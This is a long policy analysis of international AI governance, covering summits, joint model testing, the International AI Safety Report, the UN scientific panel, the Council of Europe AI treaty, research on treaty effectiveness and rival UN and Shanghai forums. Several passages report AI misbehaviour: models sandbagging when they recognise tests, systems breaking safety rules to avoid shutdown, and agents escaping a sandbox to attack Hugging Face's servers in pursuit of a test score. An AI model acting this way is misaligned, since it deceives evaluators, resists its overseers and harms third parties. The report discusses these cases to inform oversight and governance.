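A summit can get leaders to agree on something quickly. The Bletchley Park summit went from announcement to declaration in less than five months, while treaties often take years just to enter into force. The summit also brought American and Chinese officials together to discuss catastrophic risk, which no existing AI body had done at that level. Later, the summit series led to the network of AI safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report, both of which continue between summits.

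The summits have no permanent staff to remind participants of the promises made at the previous one, and each depends on a country willing to pay for it. In January 2026, Switzerland offered to host the 2027 summit and planned to cover the costs from its existing budget and outside contributions, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *AI Summit 2027* (2026). A host that pays for a summit will want to discuss its own priorities, and nothing obliges it to take up its predecessor's. This hurt the Seoul commitments, because Britain and South Korea set a deadline that fell at a French summit on a different subject.

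ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records calls to make the summit series more permanent. Governments could do this cheaply. The OECD already collects safety reports from many of the same companies, and its staff could list which signatories have a framework, what each has changed and whether it gave reasons. METR and SaferAI have shown that a few people can do most of this work from public documents. But only governments can use a meeting of heads of state to embarrass a company that is missing from the list.

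Switzerland controls the Geneva agenda, so it could add such a review without waiting for a secretariat. The review would come 28 months after the companies' deadline.

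## Joint testing and shared scientific assessment

The network of AI safety institutes tests models jointly, while the International AI Safety Report and a newer UN panel assess the research on AI's capabilities and risks. Governments and companies are free to ignore the information that all three provide.

### Ten members and three joint tests

The network began in November 2024. The AI Security Institute (2026), Britain's testing body, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

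Institutes need to compare their methods because small differences can change a result. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a practice server on one attempt in five. An institute that allows one attempt per test will record a 20% success rate, while an institute in another country that allows five independent attempts, and counts the test as passed if any of them succeeds, will record about 67%. If both countries required extra safeguards above 50%, the same agent would need them only in the second country.

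| Joint test | Subject | Leading institutes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1: general knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom |
| July 2025 | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan |

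The second exercise aimed to find a better shared way to test models across many languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. An AI system and human reviewers marked the answers. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI marker and the humans did not always agree. An institute that relied on automated marking could therefore reach a different result from one that used native speakers.

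Language errors can be dangerous in medicine. In its first report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes machine translation for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A hospital that used AI to write discharge letters in a local language would want to know about such errors before patients received the letters.

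The third exercise tested agents, which are harder to test because they use tools and take many steps. The EU's AI Office was one of three network members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, so the exercise is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. The AI Security Institute does not list the United States among the participants, although it is a founding member of the network and is home to most of the leading developers.

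Comparable results can still be wrong. The UN panel warns in its report that models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and that some can recognise a test and may do worse on purpose. If ten institutes used the same flawed test, they would all get the same wrong answer, and their agreement would make that answer look reliable.

### New names and voluntary access

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and placed more emphasis on crime and national security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its mandate also changed, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, and the United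 Kingdom became its coordinator.

The new name describes what the network was already doing, so the change may barely affect the tests. But a body set up to measure AI has less reason to comment on whether a model is safe to release. In 2026 the network published voluntary best practices for evaluation.

Most of this work depends on companies' permission. The UN panel found that some laws require disclosure, but that government experts mainly see the test data developers choose to share. If a company refuses, the EU's AI Office can demand information, evaluate the model itself and impose fines. The British institute has no such powers. It could test the model as a customer after its release, but it would probably not get the version without safeguards that it would need to measure the model's full abilities. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*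 notes that the US federal process is also voluntary.

Open-weight models avoid the problem because every institute can download and run exactly the same version. This makes them convenient for joint tests, but many of the most capable models are closed. Some newer methods also need access to a model's internal workings, which outsiders can get for a closed model only if the developer agrees. For example, researchers can train a program to read a model's internal activity and predict whether the model is being honest.

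Joint testing would be more valuable if countries accepted one another's results. Kenya could then rely on a British test instead of negotiating access with each developer. Biometric Update points out that even a UN convention on AI would not settle whether one jurisdiction would recognise another's evaluations. The network's common methods would make recognition easier, but the British institute would also need the right to share its findings.

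### Who writes the scientific reports

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the chair and the experts had full discretion over the content. The reviewers included companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

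The UN panel has a broader political base. In September 2024, UN advisers called for a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) (The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024)). The General Assembly created it in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, and in February 2026 appointed 40 experts for three years. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China and Russia in favour, according to Newswav's *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*. The panel still includes two Americans, along with two Chinese and two German members. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel peace laureate, co-chair it.

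The panel first met online on 3 March 2026 and presented a preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July, 22 months after the advisers proposed the panel. The IAEA first inspected a reactor more than eight years after Eisenhower proposed the agency, but inspectors need the right to enter facilities, and a panel that summarises research does not.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
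| Governments' part in choosing people | Nominate advisers | Appoint all 40 members through the General Assembly | Nominate authors and elect the leadership |
| Governments' part in the text | Comment through their advisers | None | Review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers |
| Who has the final say | The chair and the experts | The members, by "broad consensus" | Experts on the chapters, governments on the summary |
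| Usual interval | About a year | A year, with briefs in between | Six to seven years |

Developing countries wanted governments to guide the UN panel's administration and have more say in nominating experts, but richer countries opposed any channel for political influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The resolution did not specify how the panel should set its working rules, because governments could not agree on much detail. In the IPCC, a plenary of member governments decides such rules.

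Keeping the panel independent of companies has been harder. The Council on Foreign Relations counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN pre umelú*. Excluding everyone with such ties would deprive the panel of people who know the technology well, since companies employ many of the leading researchers.

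The panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for their support. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed AI companies it has assessed, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. These ties do not show that anyone changed a finding. But because no government approves its text, the panel depends heavily on its reputation for independence and would be wise to publish its members' and donors' interests in full.

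Bengio's role in both projects should help them avoid duplicating work, but it also means governments should not treat the two reports as independent opinions. The UN report cites the Safety Report for several of its main points, including the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

### What the UN panel found

The July report concludes that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to measure or govern it. It finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and notes that in laboratory tests some systems broke safety rules to avoid being shut down. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" about when to act, much the same as Collingridge's dilemma.

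The panel was more cautious on other questions. It could not tell whether AI's gains on individual tasks will add up to faster growth across the economy, or how AI will affect jobs overall. It found that AI is making it easier for people without much expertise to develop biological weapons, but that the size of this risk is poorly understood. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found little evidence on how well they work. Resolution 79/325 excludes military AI from the panel's work, so the panel cannot assess some of the uses that rival governments worry about most.

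OpenAI's agents escaped from their test around 9 July, three days after the panel presented its report. On 21 September the panel published its first thematic brief, which covered the resulting attack on Hugging Face. The brief defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports Bengio's statement that all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

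The panel's first explanation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. If that is right, better sandboxes will help for a while, but a more capable agent may learn to plan around them. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable.

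The incident supports the first explanation more firmly than the second. Nobody disputes that the agents escaped a sandbox that should have contained them. It is partly a matter of interpretation whether they had "goals of their own" or were pursuing a high test score by any available means. The difference matters less for governments than it may seem, because an agent that breaks into another company's servers to improve its score is already outside its developer's control.

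### What the climate panel achieved

The IPCC, founded in 1988, is the usual model for an AI panel. It gave governments a common account of the climate, which negotiators could use without first arguing about whose scientists to believe. Governments approve its summaries line by line, which makes the findings harder for them to disown later. The IPCC also did the less famous work of writing the methods that countries use to count their greenhouse gas emissions. The institute network is trying to do something similar for AI tests, and any agreement on limits would need such shared methods.

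The science of climate change took a long time to settle. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC expected that scientists would need a decade or more to detect human-caused warming unequivocally. In 2021 it called human influence on the climate unequivocal. By then, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher than in 1990.

Governments negotiated the climate convention while the science was still uncertain, and adopted it in 1992, only two years after the first IPCC report. As the science became more certain, they still did not agree on how to divide the cuts. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for richer countries, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement sets a shared temperature goal but lets each country choose its own contribution. Scientists can estimate how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit before warming passes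 a given level, but how much of that India or the United States should get depends on what people think is fair.

Acting on the facts can also cost a country money, even if it accepts them. At the 2018 climate conference in Katowice, four major oil producers (the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait) refused to "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5 degrees of warming that governments had requested.

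The United States and China have most of the leading AI developers, so a limit on frontier models would burden them most, while an accident or attack could harm people anywhere. Even if both accepted that a certain kind of model was dangerous, they would still have to decide who stops first, who checks compliance, and what happens to the country that is ahead. The UN panel's findings may also be less readily accepted than the IPCC's, because the United States voted against the panel and no government has to approve its text.

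The Council on Foreign Relations is more optimistic, and argues that climate and biodiversity show how science can spur collective action when a panel is both credible and politically legitimate. The climate treaties support this, but they also show that action can fall far short of what scientists say is needed.

### Ten months between reports

The UN panel's next annual report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. If the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, as the panel's cited estimates suggest, it would grow between 2.7-fold and 5.7-fold in the ten months between reports. Over six years, the length of a shorter IPCC cycle, it would grow at least 1,200-fold, and about 260,000-fold at the faster rate.

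A yearly report is therefore much better suited to AI than the IPCC's schedule, and is often enough for subjects that change slowly. The panel's findings on which countries own most of the computing power, or which languages AI handles badly, will probably still be useful in May. Its test scores will go out of date sooner. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

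Both projects have tried to fill the gaps between their full reports with shorter publications. The Safety Report published two short updates in late 2025. By February 2026, Bengio had identified the rapid rise of autonomous agents as one of the main changes since the first edition, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The UN panel took ten weeks to produce its brief on the Hugging Face attack, which is quick enough to inform a new law but far too slow to warn other companies during an attack. Briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one as an advance unedited version.

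More frequent reports would not fix the shortage of evidence. The panel's mandate is to assess existing research, and it has no right to inspect developers' systems or demand their records. After the September brief, UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from leading AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The panel met in person for the second time in Barbados in November, the same month as a summit there on the gap between AI's risks and countries' ability to respond, which Guterres agreed to co-host (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). Unless governments require companies to share more, more frequent reports will mostly summarize what companies have chosen to reveal.

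## The Council of Europe treaty and the evidence on whether treaties work

The principles, summits, joint tests and scientific reports leave governments free to do nothing. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the only completed attempt to give them legal duties about how people use AI. The Council, whose 46 member states also run the European Court of Human Rights, opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024, but more than two years later it does not yet bind any country.

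### Five years to a text

The Council of Europe's ministers made AI a priority in July 2019, and that September they set up a committee to study whether a treaty was feasible. A second committee took over in 2022 to write one. According to GPPi, European Commission officials did not want a treaty that conflicted with the unfinished AI Act, so they slowed the talks until EU governments gave them negotiating instructions in November 2022. Serious negotiation began only in spring 2023 and ended in March 2024. The ministers adopted the text on 17 May.

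The EU and 11 states outside the Council of Europe, including the United States and the Vatican, also took part, as TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports. China, India and Russia did not. Sixty-eight people from civil society, universities and companies could attend the main sessions, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text.

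### What parties have to do

The treaty requires its parties to make sure that people who design, use or retire AI systems respect existing human rights, but it creates no new ones. Parties must also follow seven principles, including equality, privacy, transparency and reliability. They can set stricter requirements for risky systems than for harmless ones.

Ghana has expressed interest in becoming an observer at the Council of Europe's AI committee. If it joined the treaty, and the hospital with the faulty discharge letters was public, the treaty would cover both the hospital and the local firm that runs the software for it. Ghana would need a body to supervise such systems, and officials would have to assess their effects on people's rights. A patient whose rights the software had seriously affected could ask for information about it and challenge the decision before an authority. But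 the treaty would give Ghana no new power over DeepSeek in China.

The Council of Europe and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, have written a voluntary method for these assessments, called HUDERIA. Any country can use it without signing the treaty. About 100 people from 30 countries attended a training course in June 2025.

Once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the Parties will oversee how governments carry it out, discuss what unclear provisions mean, and possibly adopt amendments or protocols. It will not be a court and cannot punish anyone. The treaty leaves the conference's rules of procedure to its members, so the first few countries to ratify will decide how much each government has to reveal about its own compliance. Strict disclosure rules would make the conference more useful but might discourage other countries from joining.

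### What negotiators gave up for signatures

Many EU governments, including Germany's and France's, preferred a flexible treaty that many countries would join to an ambitious one that few would. They could accept a flexible treaty because the AI Act would bind companies in Europe regardless of the treaty's terms.

The most contentious question was whether to cover private companies. The EU wanted the treaty to apply to them unless a country opted out. The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, wanted it to apply only if a country opted in. The Biden administration had little authority over AI companies without a new law from Congress, and its negotiators said they could not sign a treaty that covered companies by default.

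The final text covers public authorities and companies acting for them. Each party must also address the risks from other companies, either by applying the treaty's own principles and duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option when it signed and Ukraine the second, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page from the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU says it will apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act.

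No party may ignore private activity completely, so GPPi goes slightly too far in describing most of it as exempt. But the second option is very loose. If the United States ratified the treaty and chose that option, American officials might present the voluntary White House accord as their measure for OpenAI and its competitors. The Conference of the Parties could discuss that measure but not overrule it.

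American officials argued for covering national security in the treaty, partly so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on how their security services use AI. But EU governments had insisted on exempting national security from the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The EU's position prevailed, so parties do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, although under the text those activities should still respect international law, including human rights law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all.

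Companies seem to have found the result easy to accept. Their attendance fell considerably after the committee released a full working draft in July 2023. The concession to the United States secured its signature, but GPPi thinks ratification under President Trump is highly unlikely.

### One ratification out of five

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. After the fifth, it enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait (LexBlog). The treaty had 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU had ratified it on 15 May, and as of 23 October was the only signatory to have done so.

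| Group | Signatories | Ratifications |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, on behalf of its 27 members | 1 | 1 |
| Council of Europe members outside the EU: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | 15 | 0 |
| Other states: Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | 5 | 0 |

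The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from members. Türkiye, which asked for a UN convention on AI in September, is a member but has not signed this treaty.

If four more signatories, including three Council of Europe members, ratified on 10 December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027. That would be almost 2.9 years after its adoption, about the average for the treaties in the earlier sample. Entry into force will probably take longer. North Macedonia, which signed in May 2026, still has to analyse what ratification would involve and adjust its laws, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

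Countries that did not take part in the negotiations have to wait even longer. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), a law journal article, notes that the Council of Europe can invite them only after the treaty is in force, and only if every party agrees. Ghana therefore cannot join yet.

### An "expressive" treaty

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the convention "expressive hard law". According to a summary by the Hungarian news site Portfolio, he argues that the convention has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. A government that signs can improve its reputation by saying it supports the world's first binding AI treaty, without having to change its laws at once.

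Signing still has some legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The duty is weak, and a government can end it by announcing that it does not intend to ratify.

Portfolio attributes the delay partly to routine causes, such as legal reviews and the need for new national rules. It also gives political reasons. Ratification would start the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually develop shared expectations about AI law. Governments may not want to limit their own choices while their competitors remain free.

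The record so far fits Jimoh's argument. Twenty-one signatories have taken credit for signing, but only the EU, which already had a law that met the requirements, has ratified. The record also fits ordinary delay, since even the EU took 20 months to ratify and half of the other signatories signed only in 2025 or 2026. If Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom still have not ratified in 2028, Jimoh's explanation will look much stronger.

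### What 224 studies found

Nobody can yet measure the AI treaty's effects, but researchers have measured those of many older treaties. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined the findings of such studies. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Only about 82 gave enough detail for their results to be pooled, and these covered 53 treaties, according to an interview in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*.

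The studies measured different things, such as trade, pollution and child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). If a treaty seems to cut child labour by 4 percentage points and the standard error is 2 points, Z is 2. Values above about 1.96 are unlikely to be due to chance alone. The team then averaged the results by field and tested which treaty features were associated with better results.

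Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable effect on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an increase in child labour. Some repressive governments may have signed it for diplomatic credit, knowing they would face few consequences for ignoring it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with one of the largest reductions in child labour.

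The table sets the main results, as Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise them, beside the AI treaty.

| Feature | Result in the study | The AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Only trade and finance treaties consistently worked | Human rights |
| Penalties, such as fines or expulsion | Associated with better results outside trade and finance | None |
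| Oversight, transparency and complaints | No association with better results | Oversight by the conference; national supervisors and complaints |
| Where governments negotiated | Measurable effects for economic organisations, none for UN agencies and human rights bodies | A human rights body |
| Number of countries negotiating | Smaller groups seemed to do better | 57 states and the EU |

The AI treaty is on the unpromising side of almost every row.

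### Reasons for caution

Choosing comparisons after seeing which give striking results is a common source of error. Hoffman's team reduced this risk by publishing a protocol in advance, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which included the comparisons by field and by type of enforcement.

The study has other problems that are harder to avoid. The world has more than 250,000 treaties. Many involve only two countries, and the study excluded those, but the 53 treaties it covers are still a small share of the rest, and an unrepresentative one because researchers study treaties that have good data. An average indistinguishable from zero can also mean there were too few good studies to detect an effect. And Z-statistics mix the size of an effect with the precision of the measurement. A cut in child labour of 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.2 has the same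 Z as a cut of 4 points with a standard error of 2, though it helps far fewer children.

The largest difficulty is working out what a treaty caused. Governments choose which treaties to join, and those that join may differ from the others in many ways. Norms can also spread to countries that never ratify, so a treaty can look useless when researchers compare members with non-members. In human rights, monitors have become stricter over time, so a country's record can appear to worsen when its behaviour has not.

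The result on penalties has the same weakness, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. If so, adding a fine to a treaty they plan to ignore might only persuade them not to sign. Poirier and Hoffman describe penalties as a design choice with the "potential" to help, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

The study also found that effects were largest around the time of signing, much smaller at ratification, and absent when a treaty entered into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may change what officials regard as normal. If that is right, an expressive treaty may have most of its effect early, and the AI treaty's slow ratification matters less than it seems. But governments may also sign a treaty after deciding to change their policies. The American case is not encouraging, since the United States signed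 the AI treaty in September 2024 and four months later a new president revoked the executive order that had shaped the country's negotiating position.

### How the ozone treaty succeeded

The Montreal Protocol is an environmental treaty that clearly worked. Its parties have phased out about 98% of the ozone-depleting substances it covers, and every member of the United Nations has joined.

The Montreal Protocol gave governments practical reasons to take part. Members restricted trade in the listed chemicals with countries that stayed out, so non-members risked losing suppliers and customers. Developing countries had ten extra years to make the first cuts, and from 1990 a fund paid much of their cost. The original 1987 text required rich countries only to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s, but within three years the parties had agreed to phase them out. The parties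 can also speed up cuts to chemicals already on the list without a new round of ratification.

The treaty was one of several causes. The United States had banned most aerosol sprays that used these chemicals in 1978, and companies were developing substitutes. Still, it is hard to see why nearly every country would have stopped using them without the trade restrictions and the fund.

The Montreal Protocol is an exception to the study's average for environmental treaties, but it fits the finding on penalties. Its task was also easier than limiting frontier AI would be. A refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, so manufacturers could comply by changing the coolant and keep selling refrigerators. A company that stopped training its most advanced models would give up the product itself.

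### Penalties or participation

Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort if they lack enforcement. This is good evidence against expecting much from the AI treaty's Conference of the Parties, but it does not show that governments would have done better with a voluntary text. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad, four years after governments adopted it. Most of the people interviewed in four rich countries said the code had not significantly changed policy.

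A treaty without penalties can also help if judges use it. Uruguay relied on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty when it defended its tobacco controls before a tribunal, and the treaty was very important to its defence, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. Uruguay has also signed the AI treaty and might use it in the same way if a company challenged its AI rules. National judges could use the treaty to decide whether an official had let an AI system override human judgement.

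This kind of benefit would matter most in countries with no AI law of their own. In the EU, ratification changes little for companies, because the AI Act already applies to them. Seven of the 15 Council of Europe members in the table are candidates to join the EU and would have to adopt the Act anyway before joining.

The study is weak evidence about how well a treaty limiting the training of frontier models would work. Its oversight category covers treaties in five fields, so the weak average effect is little indication of how effective inspectors who can count chips in a data centre would be. In Gan's model of a pause, the threat of a renewed race deters violations instead of a penalty clause.

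The United States would almost certainly have rejected fines in the Council of Europe treaty, since it refused even a default duty to regulate its companies. For a future UN treaty, Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, would accept having few members in exchange for a strong text, and would have those members try to recruit others. The finding on smaller negotiating groups gives this approach some support. The EU, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom could copy the ozone treaty and restrict AI trade with countries that stayed out. But most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so restricting trade with those two countries would cut the four off from the best models.

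## The United Nations, the Shanghai organisation and the US–China dialogue

Any serious limit on frontier AI needs both the United States and China, but they disagree about where to negotiate one. China favours the United Nations and has founded its own organisation in Shanghai. The Trump administration rejects UN authority over AI, has stayed out of the Shanghai organisation and deals with Beijing directly. Many other governments are taking part in more than one of these efforts.

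### Two days in Geneva

UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. They promised in the compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular forum on how to govern it. They took 11 months to agree the terms, which are set out in General Assembly resolution 79/325, and another ten to hold the forum's first meeting.

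That forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. All 193 UN members could attend, so at least 30 did not send delegations. A five-minute speech from each delegation would have taken more than 13 hours in total, so two days gave governments hardly any time to negotiate after stating their positions.

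UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. He was probably right that most of these governments were newcomers, because the number is close to the UN's 2024 estimate that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven main AI initiatives. But his claim is hard to believe if taken literally, because UNESCO's members had adopted a recommendation on AI in 2021.

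The two co-chairs then wrote a summary, which governments did not have to approve. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

- AI could do a lot for development, provided governments weigh its risks and countries build skills as well as getting access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
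- Governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

Hardly any government would object to these points, and none of them requires a country to pay, report or stop anything. The second point matters most to countries without much computing power. In Geneva, Guterres announced a fund for AI and a network for building skills. By November the network had 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The fund sought about $3 billion in initial pledges but still had no named donors. By comparison, France announced €109 billion of AI investment in the week of its own summit.

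Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, where they see the scientific panel and the Dialogue as signs of growing agreement on AI governance based on human rights. They belong to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had proposed a similar panel to the UN's advisers, so they are judging something they helped bring about.

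### Washington's objection to the UN

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House complained that the UN and other international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. It also accused Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026, American diplomats said the UN was exceeding its mandate.

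These objections are to UN authority, and the same administration has endorsed other kinds of cooperation, such as the voluntary New Delhi Declaration. But the panel and the Dialogue have no authority, so Washington is mostly objecting to what they might become. This worry is reasonable because the IAEA also began with almost no power. In the General Assembly, the United States would have one vote out of 193 on how to govern an industry that its companies lead.

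China voted for the panel and presents the UN as the main place to govern AI. It has had to give up little for this support so far, because no UN body has asked it to limit its models or let anyone inspect them.

### A request for a framework within a year

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the General Assembly, the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, issued a declaration endorsed by 20 countries and the EU. The countries included Germany, South Africa, Canada, Australia, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026). More than 30 countries later backed it. The declaration calls for AI to remain under human control and for governments to explore an international body that would set and enforce standards. Enforcing standards would go well beyond anything the UN does on AI now,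 but the declaration commits its backers only to exploring the idea.

Two months later the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. In his opening speech on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). In his closing call that day, he asked members only to "begin discussions" on a framework (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

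The framework would include shared safety measures, common testing methods, basic transparency rules, and independent evaluation of advanced models. Guterres also wants countries to report serious incidents across borders. He does not want a single set of global rules, and the organisers did not try to negotiate a treaty.

Governments could probably agree on a text by November 2027, since the OECD took about 12 months to go from an expert group to its AI principles. They could settle it at the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and the Geneva AI summit that June. Independent oversight would be much harder, because the overseers would need access to models that companies in most countries are free to withhold. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do the persuading. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*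 found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

Many countries could not yet implement such a framework. Rich countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six in total, according to UN figures in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. A government without a team could join a reporting system and still have nobody to receive warnings.

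In a video message to the summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security, and that companies should have to accept its principles to get access to markets. Companies that rejected the voluntary text would then face a commercial penalty. This would work only if the governments of large markets were willing to turn away models that businesses there already use.

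### The Shanghai organisation

China moved faster. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement less than a year later.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 July 2025 | China proposes the organisation |
| February 2026 | President Putin backs the proposal in talks with President Xi |
| 16 July 2026 | 29 countries sign the agreement in Shanghai |
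| 30–31 July 2026 | Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam sign |
| 6 November 2026 | China's legislature ratifies the agreement |
| By 9 November 2026 | The number of founding members reaches 38 |
| 18 November 2026 | Russia announces that it has accepted the agreement |

The date of the proposal comes from RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), and the names of the eight later signatories come from the Beijing news site Qianlong (2026).

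China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation of governments that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The Russian government's list of functions is more practical. According to the news agency Interfax (2026), members would bring their technical standards closer together, help AI systems work with one another and support open-source development. Klerk.ru (2026), a Russian business site, reports that they would also share technology, coordinate national strategies and run joint research and training.

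The official Chinese and Russian summaries leave out how members will vote and who will pay. Those rules may matter more than the organisation's aims. If each member has one vote and decisions need a majority, the ten African countries among the first signatories could have real influence. If China pays most of the budget, it could decide which projects go ahead regardless of how members vote.

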